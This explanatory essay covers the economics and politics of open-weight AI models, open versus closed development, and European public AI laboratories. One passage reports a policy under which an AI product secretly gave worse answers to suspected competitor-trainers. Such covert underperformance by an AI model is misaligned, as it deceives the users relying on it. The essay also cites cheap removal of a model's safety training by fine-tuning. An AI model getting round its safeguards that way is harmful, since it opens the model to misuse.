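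Public projects can use the same methods. Ai2 used distillation in training Olmo 3, which did better than other fully open models of its size and several open-weight ones while training on about a sixth as many tokens. But public projects lack the hundreds of millions of dollars that even the follower companies spend.

### Why give a model away?

A company that sells something people need to run a model may earn more if the model is free. Suppose a customer will pay up to $15 a month for an AI assistant. If the model's owner charges $9, a cloud company can charge at most $6 for the computing. If the weights are free, the cloud company can charge more, or keep its price at $6 and attract people who would not have paid $15. Nvidia sells chips and gives away its Nemotron models. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers, so free models suit them too. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee,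 Li and Widder, 2026) points to the same pattern in open-source software, where firms often share one layer to keep an advantage in another.

Meta earns its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the release of Llama 3.1 in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that outside developers would improve Meta's models and that public scrutiny would make them safer. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as its phone apps depend on Apple's.

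Lambert thinks the Chinese companies released their weights mainly for practical reasons. They needed customers, attention and technical feedback, particularly from the San Francisco area, and few people there would have tried an unknown company's paid service. Releasing the weights also lets businesses that would not send their data to China run the models on their own machines. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly committed the country to open-source AI in July 2026, which gives the companies a political reason to continue.

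Free models also hurt competitors. If customers can get a model that is nearly as good for just the cost of running it, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot charge as much and have less to spend on their next models. Investors may also value the two companies less. Lambert expects both effects to slow the leading companies somewhat, but not to stop them from becoming some of the most valuable in the world.

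Most of these benefits take time to arrive. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness to model owners covered less than half of the immediate costs. By their account, owners release models mainly for what they expect to gain later, so a company that comes to expect less has a strong reason to stop.

### Why companies change their minds

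In 2025, reports said that Meta's leaders were discussing whether to drop Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model meant for open release, in favour of a closed one. Meta changed course in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark but kept the weights private. People could use the model free in the Meta AI app, and Meta said it planned to offer open versions eventually. By October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed Muse beside Llama among the families with downloadable weights, which suggests that Meta had released at least one version by then.

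Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models since 2023, but from mid-2024 it usually sold access to its best ones only through its cloud. In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In November it launched another flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

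Other companies have moved towards openness. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models in 2025 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. But two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scores 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

In most of these cases, the company released a model it could not easily sell. An unknown company gains users from a free model and loses little revenue. Once people will pay for its best model, any rival that hosts the weights takes customers from it. Training costs also rise each year, so the company needs that revenue more. Companies also cite safety as a reason to keep weights private, which the next section examines.

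### Do free weights spread power?

In *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that releasing weights does little to reduce the power of large companies. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and build on an open model. But almost nobody outside the large companies has the computing power, data and paid labour to make another, and most people who want to offer the model to many users have to rent computers from the same few firms. Openness can even strengthen those firms. Meta developed PyTorch, the free software most researchers use to train models, and people who learn it produce work that fits easily into Meta's own systems.

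Lee and colleagues extend the argument to models that people run on their own computers. They examined 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, the volunteer-started program that makes this possible. Independent contributors made about 65 per cent of the changes in its first months and about 30 per cent by 2026. Chip companies and model makers increasingly made the rest, and Hugging Face hired the founding team in February 2026. The researchers conclude that control is passing to hardware makers and Hugging Face. However, company employees also write most of Linux, which people remain free to copy and change. Llama.cpp now runs on 17 kinds of hardware, partly because of chip makers' contributions.

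Nagle and Yue studied prices rather than power, but their results partly answer Widder, Whittaker and West. Only a closed model's owner and its partners can sell access to it. In September 2025 customers could get GPT-5 from OpenAI or Microsoft, whereas 16 companies competed to sell access to DeepSeek-V3. In data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, closed models cost a usage-weighted average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Not all of that difference comes from competition, because the models also differ in size and quality. Open models with more sellers tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

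Low prices had not yet led most customers to switch. Open models handled about 20 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and earned 4 per cent of the revenue. To estimate what customers were missing, Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which an open model was both cheaper than a closed one and better on a standard test. Moving all such use to the open model would have cut spending by about 71 per cent. For the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, that gives:

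$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion a year

Open models had already saved their users much less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion. The estimate of potential savings also assumes that test scores measure everything customers care about, and open-weight models may do worse in practice than their scores suggest. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* reports Nagle's view that some customers have good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the cost of rebuilding software around a new model or worries about security. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

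Use of open-weight models has grown quickly since then. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had made seven of them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief as saying that cheaper models could do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the market and attracts people who like to compare models, so closed models probably still lead overall.

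Both arguments can be right because they concern different things. Free weights give customers a choice of sellers and let institutions run a model privately, as Ticino does with Apertus. But customers have no say in what the next model will be or whether its maker will release it. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, nobody could take back Kimi K3.1 Pro, and people could go on adapting it for years. But its users would have to find another company that releases a newer model's weights, or keep using one that falls further behind the frontier each year.

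## Arguments for and against building advanced AI in the open

People who agree on why open projects trail may still disagree about whether to help them catch up. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that even researchers who worried about AI safety were divided over openness. Some feared that whoever built AGI first would gain too much power, while others feared that openness would give everyone access to dangerous tools.

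### Power and dependence

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues for openness mainly because he worries about concentrated power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) compares AI to railways and electricity, which changed who could build things and who grew rich. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks fear of misuse has led people to treat concentration as a safety measure, while he considers it a danger in itself.

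Konwinski's example is a 2026 Anthropic policy that allowed the company's product to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski was bothered less by the policy itself than by the company's assumption that it had the right to impose it. He thinks many of the people who run these companies are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system".

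Konwinski also points to the internet, which telephone and computer companies might have controlled if engineers had not kept its basic protocols open. The comparison is weaker for frontier models because anyone can follow a protocol for free, while a training run of Grok 4's size costs about $1.1 billion. Konwinski concedes that an open project would not match the largest companies' budgets.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers with more computing power and data have the advantage. Openness about methods therefore shifts influence towards the owners of hardware. Bostrom thought this would spread power fairly widely, because many countries and companies owned computers, whereas one small group might find a crucial algorithm and keep it secret. By the end of 2025, however,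 five companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Open research is therefore a weaker check on power than he expected, though it still prevents a company from dominating through a secret method.

Governments also worry about relying on foreign suppliers. An institution that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the maker later decides, as the canton of Ticino can with Apertus. But a country that trains its own models still needs chips. The European Union is seeking bids for up to seven very large AI computing centres, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid to catch up*, points out that the chips would still be American. A supplier that cut Europe off could delay the training of new models, though it could not disable those already running.

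### Inspection by outsiders

Konwinski also argues that openness makes AI safer. Medicine and aviation improved because people could challenge one another's assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants AI researchers to be able to do the same.

Bostrom suggested two reasons why outsiders might help more with safety than with performance. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what a system can do, but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may correct that bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety because everyone benefits from it, while much of the reward for better performance goes to the developer. Bostrom thought that without some difference of this kind, openness would just speed up both kinds of work.

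The developer's choice of what to release determines what outsiders can check. Anyone with the weights can test a model as often as they like and study the numbers inside it. Tracing an answer to its source usually also requires the training text. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace, for example, searches the training data of its Olmo models for passages that match an answer. Few people can afford to repeat a whole training run, because even the final 56 days of computing for Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million.

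One reply is that inspection doesn't require public release. A company can give selected auditors access to a private model, and Bostrom favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work without revealing too much else. But unless the law sets the terms, the company chooses the auditors and decides what they see.

### Languages and uses that markets neglect

Companies have little reason to serve a small group of customers. Suppose it costs $1 million to collect recordings and build a good speech model for a language with 100,000 speakers. If 3 per cent of them pay $5 a month, the company receives:

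3,000 × $5 × 12 = $180,000 a year

It would need more than five years to recover its money, even if running the model cost nothing. A public body or the speakers themselves might still think the model worth having.

Yann LeCun, who advises Project Tapestry, lists cultural diversity among the benefits of open AI in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He expects AI systems to control most of what people read and watch, and thinks companies owning those systems is a greater danger than people misusing open ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds that people hold a great deal of private data they would not give to an AI company, but might let a shared model learn from it if the data never left their own computers.

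However, large companies now cover many languages as a by-product of training on the whole web. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, for example, did slightly better on multilingual tests than the much larger Apertus 1.5. Such tests cover only languages for which somebody has written questions, so models may still do badly in the smallest languages. But a community can often adapt a company's released weights, so the needs of these communities are a better argument for open weights and local data than for training a model from scratch. Some communities, such as the Māori speakers who contributed recordings to their broadcaster, also do not want full openness.

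### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model can change the model or switch it off, but it can't do either to copies that people have already downloaded. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release, partly for this reason. Safeguards added in training offer limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train the model further, and this can remove them. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

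Defenders of release reply that an open model's risks should be judged against what people could already do using other models, books and the web. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by this added, or marginal, risk. They also point out that running a powerful model for many users takes specialised hardware, mostly in data centres, where governments can still intervene. This doesn't apply to small models that run on a laptop. If open models trail the frontier by several months, security teams can use that time to fix weaknesses that the leading closed models have revealed.

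The strength of these replies depends on what the model can do. Ticino benefits from knowing that nobody can take its translator away. But if a model could help many people make a weapon, a mistaken release couldn't be undone, and the developer would have to judge the danger beforehand from tests that might miss it. A good record with today's open weights therefore doesn't settle whether to release a much more capable model.

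### Who answers for a run without an owner

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, which has no coordinator. In a fully decentralised run, machines would assign work to one another, new machines could join without approval, and training would continue when some machines left. If the resulting model caused harm, courts and regulators might find nobody to hold responsible or to instruct. Researchers at MIT who favour decentralised AI also warn of accountability gaps, according to PYMNTS's *Decentralization Emerges as a Test of Big Tech’s AI Power*.

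Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training network had become fully decentralised. Companies organised the Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B training runs in 2026, so somebody was answerable for each. This is a good reply for now to the concern that nobody is accountable, but it gets weaker as projects come closer to their stated aim of having nobody in charge.

*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* goes further and argues that splitting a model among many independent machines makes frontier AI less risky than today's methods do. The argument has some merit. If no participant has all the weights, the model stops working when enough participants leave, whereas anyone can keep a complete copy of an ordinary open-weight model. But participants who earn money from the model would have a reason to stay, even after others concluded it was dangerous.

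Training models across many sites could also complicate regulation. Some rules and proposals use training compute as a rough measure of how capable a model will be, and they are easiest to enforce when training happens in a few large data centres with known owners. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, think the worry is overstated for now, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for frontier training, even when they combine several sites. Post-training could change this because it is easier to distribute.

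### Scarce computing spread thin

Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and his colleague Morten Irgens object to scattering public money. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argue that Europe needs both computers in many places and a single centre with its own staff, equipment and long-term funding.

The UK's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors, illustrates the problem. If all of them trained one model for 100 days at 25 per cent utilisation, they could perform:

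5,448 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.25 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the computing used for the first Apertus model, but only about a fortieth of what Grok 4 used. If 100 projects shared the machine equally, each would get 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a quarter of what Covenant-72B used.

Sharing makes more sense for research than for building one large model, since nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. BigScience's choice of size for BLOOM, for example, soon looked like a mistake. Konwinski hopes a shortage of processors will push open researchers towards designs and safety methods that the large companies overlook. DeepSeek has shown this can happen, but testing a promising idea against the best models still requires a large training run.

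### Openness and racing

Bostrom's main concern was that openness, by which he meant publishing code and discoveries as soon as practicable, would make the race to build superintelligent AI closer. If everyone can use the leaders' methods, more developers come close to the frontier, and the leader cannot delay as long without being overtaken.

He described two ways this could harm safety. First, a developer that has built a very powerful system might need six more months to make it controllable. It could stop to do that work if it had a year's lead, but with only a month's lead, stopping would let another developer, possibly a less careful one, overtake it. Second, the safe version of a system might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer far in front could accept the slower version for a while, but in a close race it might lose the lead.

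A larger number of competitors makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless. If each of n developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9^n

This comes to 27 per cent for three developers and 88 per cent for twenty. Real developers influence one another, so the figures only illustrate the reasoning.

Bostrom also thought openness could ease the pressure of a race, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if a rival wins have less reason to cut corners on safety. But this works only if they trust the promise to share. A developer could avoid much of the harm by publishing freely while AI was weak and stopping when it became dangerous, but its rivals would then have no reason to rely on its openness. He doubted that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check, since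 systems built from the same public code might share the same fault.

His overall view was tentative. He expected more openness to be beneficial in the near term, but thought it could increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe later by making the race closer. But he thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year, so someone who gives priority to people alive today has more reason to want powerful AI soon.

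Open-weight models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a leader that paused for six months would probably have lost its lead to one of them. A pause would have been hard even if all weights had been private, because closed models were also close to each other. Grok 4 and GPT-5, both closed, came out within a month of each other in 2025 with similar scores. Volunteer and university projects are too far behind to add much pressure against pausing, so Bostrom's argument applies mainly to companies near the frontier that publish their methods or weights.

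### Institutions that could do the work

Several groups want new institutions to build AI for the public, but they disagree about how centralized these should be. The most popular model for them is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded it in 1954 to rebuild science after the war, and its member states still fund it, according to Chatham House.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, uses "CERN for AI" to mean a single international facility that would do all frontier training. In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, uses it to mean a European laboratory. Konwinski proposes a research commons shared by universities, companies and the public. The table compares these plans with national research clouds, which lend computers to scientists, and with smaller systems that do not try to reach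 the frontier.

| Proposal | What it would centralise | What it would open |
|---|---|---|
| One facility for all frontier training | all the largest training runs | finished models, under an international inspectorate |
| European laboratory | staff at one site and computing at up to five | research that is safe to publish, with the rest kept secure |
| Research commons | computing, money and support staff | research and access to the best models |
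| Research cloud | computers | computer time for approved projects, which decide what to publish |
| Smaller independent systems | very little | ways to use and adapt AI without a frontier company |

A publicly owned laboratory might not publish its weights. CFG wants strong security for them. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging the leading companies' efforts into one project that is both highly secure and transparent. This would end the race among those companies and give governments a single place to inspect. It would also create the concentration of power that Konwinski fears, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the project.

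In CFG's plan, member countries would have the final say, and two boards of independent experts would advise on the laboratory's mission and on when to scale up or release systems. Programme directors would fund outside teams, and the laboratory's own staff would do the work that needed more secrecy. CFG expects the plan to cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about a year.

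CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, equal in peak speed to about a million H100s. The estimate was reasonable, since the five leading developers later had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s each on average. The EU's existing AI Factories, which serve start-ups and researchers, could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 GB200s.

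*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the name "CERN for AI" covers incompatible plans. It cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 proposals and three existing projects. The version most likely to improve safety would merge the leading companies, but the author does not expect them to agree. Governments might fund a new laboratory instead, which the author thinks would remain two or three generations behind. The essay recommends a treaty that bans the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection agency, because the author thinks enforcement is a bigger obstacle to safety than a lack of research. Someone who thinks a lack of research is the bigger obstacle has more reason to support the laboratory.

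CERN's history is also an imperfect guide because a public AI laboratory would compete with companies for staff and chips. No company was racing CERN to find the Higgs boson or offering physicists several times their salaries to join the search.

### Europe's first attempt

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to pool Europe's AI resources in a way similar to CERN, according to The Next Web (2024). On 2 December 2026 seven countries and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI, a non-profit laboratory, has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research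 lab*.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised the laboratory €800 million of support over five years. This departs from CERN's model of public funding. An association of European AI researchers, quoted in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, attributes CERN's success partly to its founding treaty and to taking only public money, which protects its decisions from private interests.

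According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, EFAI will have 100 million processor-hours a year, ten times what Switzerland committed to Apertus and related models. But a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 562 million hours on H800s, or more than five years of EFAI's supply. The laboratory will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, according to the same summary. That is more realistic with this much computing than repeating what the largest companies already do.

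Europe's larger plans depend on money that governments have not yet promised. The call for seven computing centres seeks €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed in July 2026. In September a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager urged Europe to hold 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*.

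### Research clouds and a commons

A research cloud is easier to set up than a new laboratory because it leaves scientists in their existing jobs. The US National Science Foundation began piloting one, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024, with computing from government agencies and companies. The European Commission launched a similar effort, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in October 2026. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among its first contributors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors can offer models, data, computing or training.

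Such clouds let researchers test and study AI without joining a company. They are much less suited to building a frontier model, since they must divide their computers among many applicants. When resources are donated, the donors can give less the next year, a problem EleutherAI also had with borrowed processors.

Konwinski's commons would add permanent support staff and enough computing for frontier work. The open research programme he already helps run is much smaller. Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) reports 125 proposals from 600 researchers at 47 institutions, with eight teams now competing for a $10 million laboratory. By the earlier estimates, $10 million is about enough to prepare and train one model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

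### Useful without matching the frontier

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and examined nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not have to match the frontier to succeed.

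The evidence, including three case studies that builders wrote about their own projects, comes largely from people with a stake in the answer. It can show that alternatives exist and work, but is weaker evidence of how many people would choose them over a company's product. Ticino's translator is one example supporting the finding. By contrast, a programmer who wants an AI system to work unaided for a whole day has a good reason to pay for one of the most advanced systems.

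Vance-Law and Bligen also conclude that most of these alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. This is largely right for the risks of racing and permanent release, since a hospital's private model or a speech recogniser for a small language adds little to either. Regulators can make the same distinction. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the first Apertus model fell below that threshold.

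Many independent systems still depend on companies for the weights they adapt. If the companies stopped releasing new ones, a public laboratory that published its weights could supply stronger models instead, even if it trailed the leading companies by a year or two.
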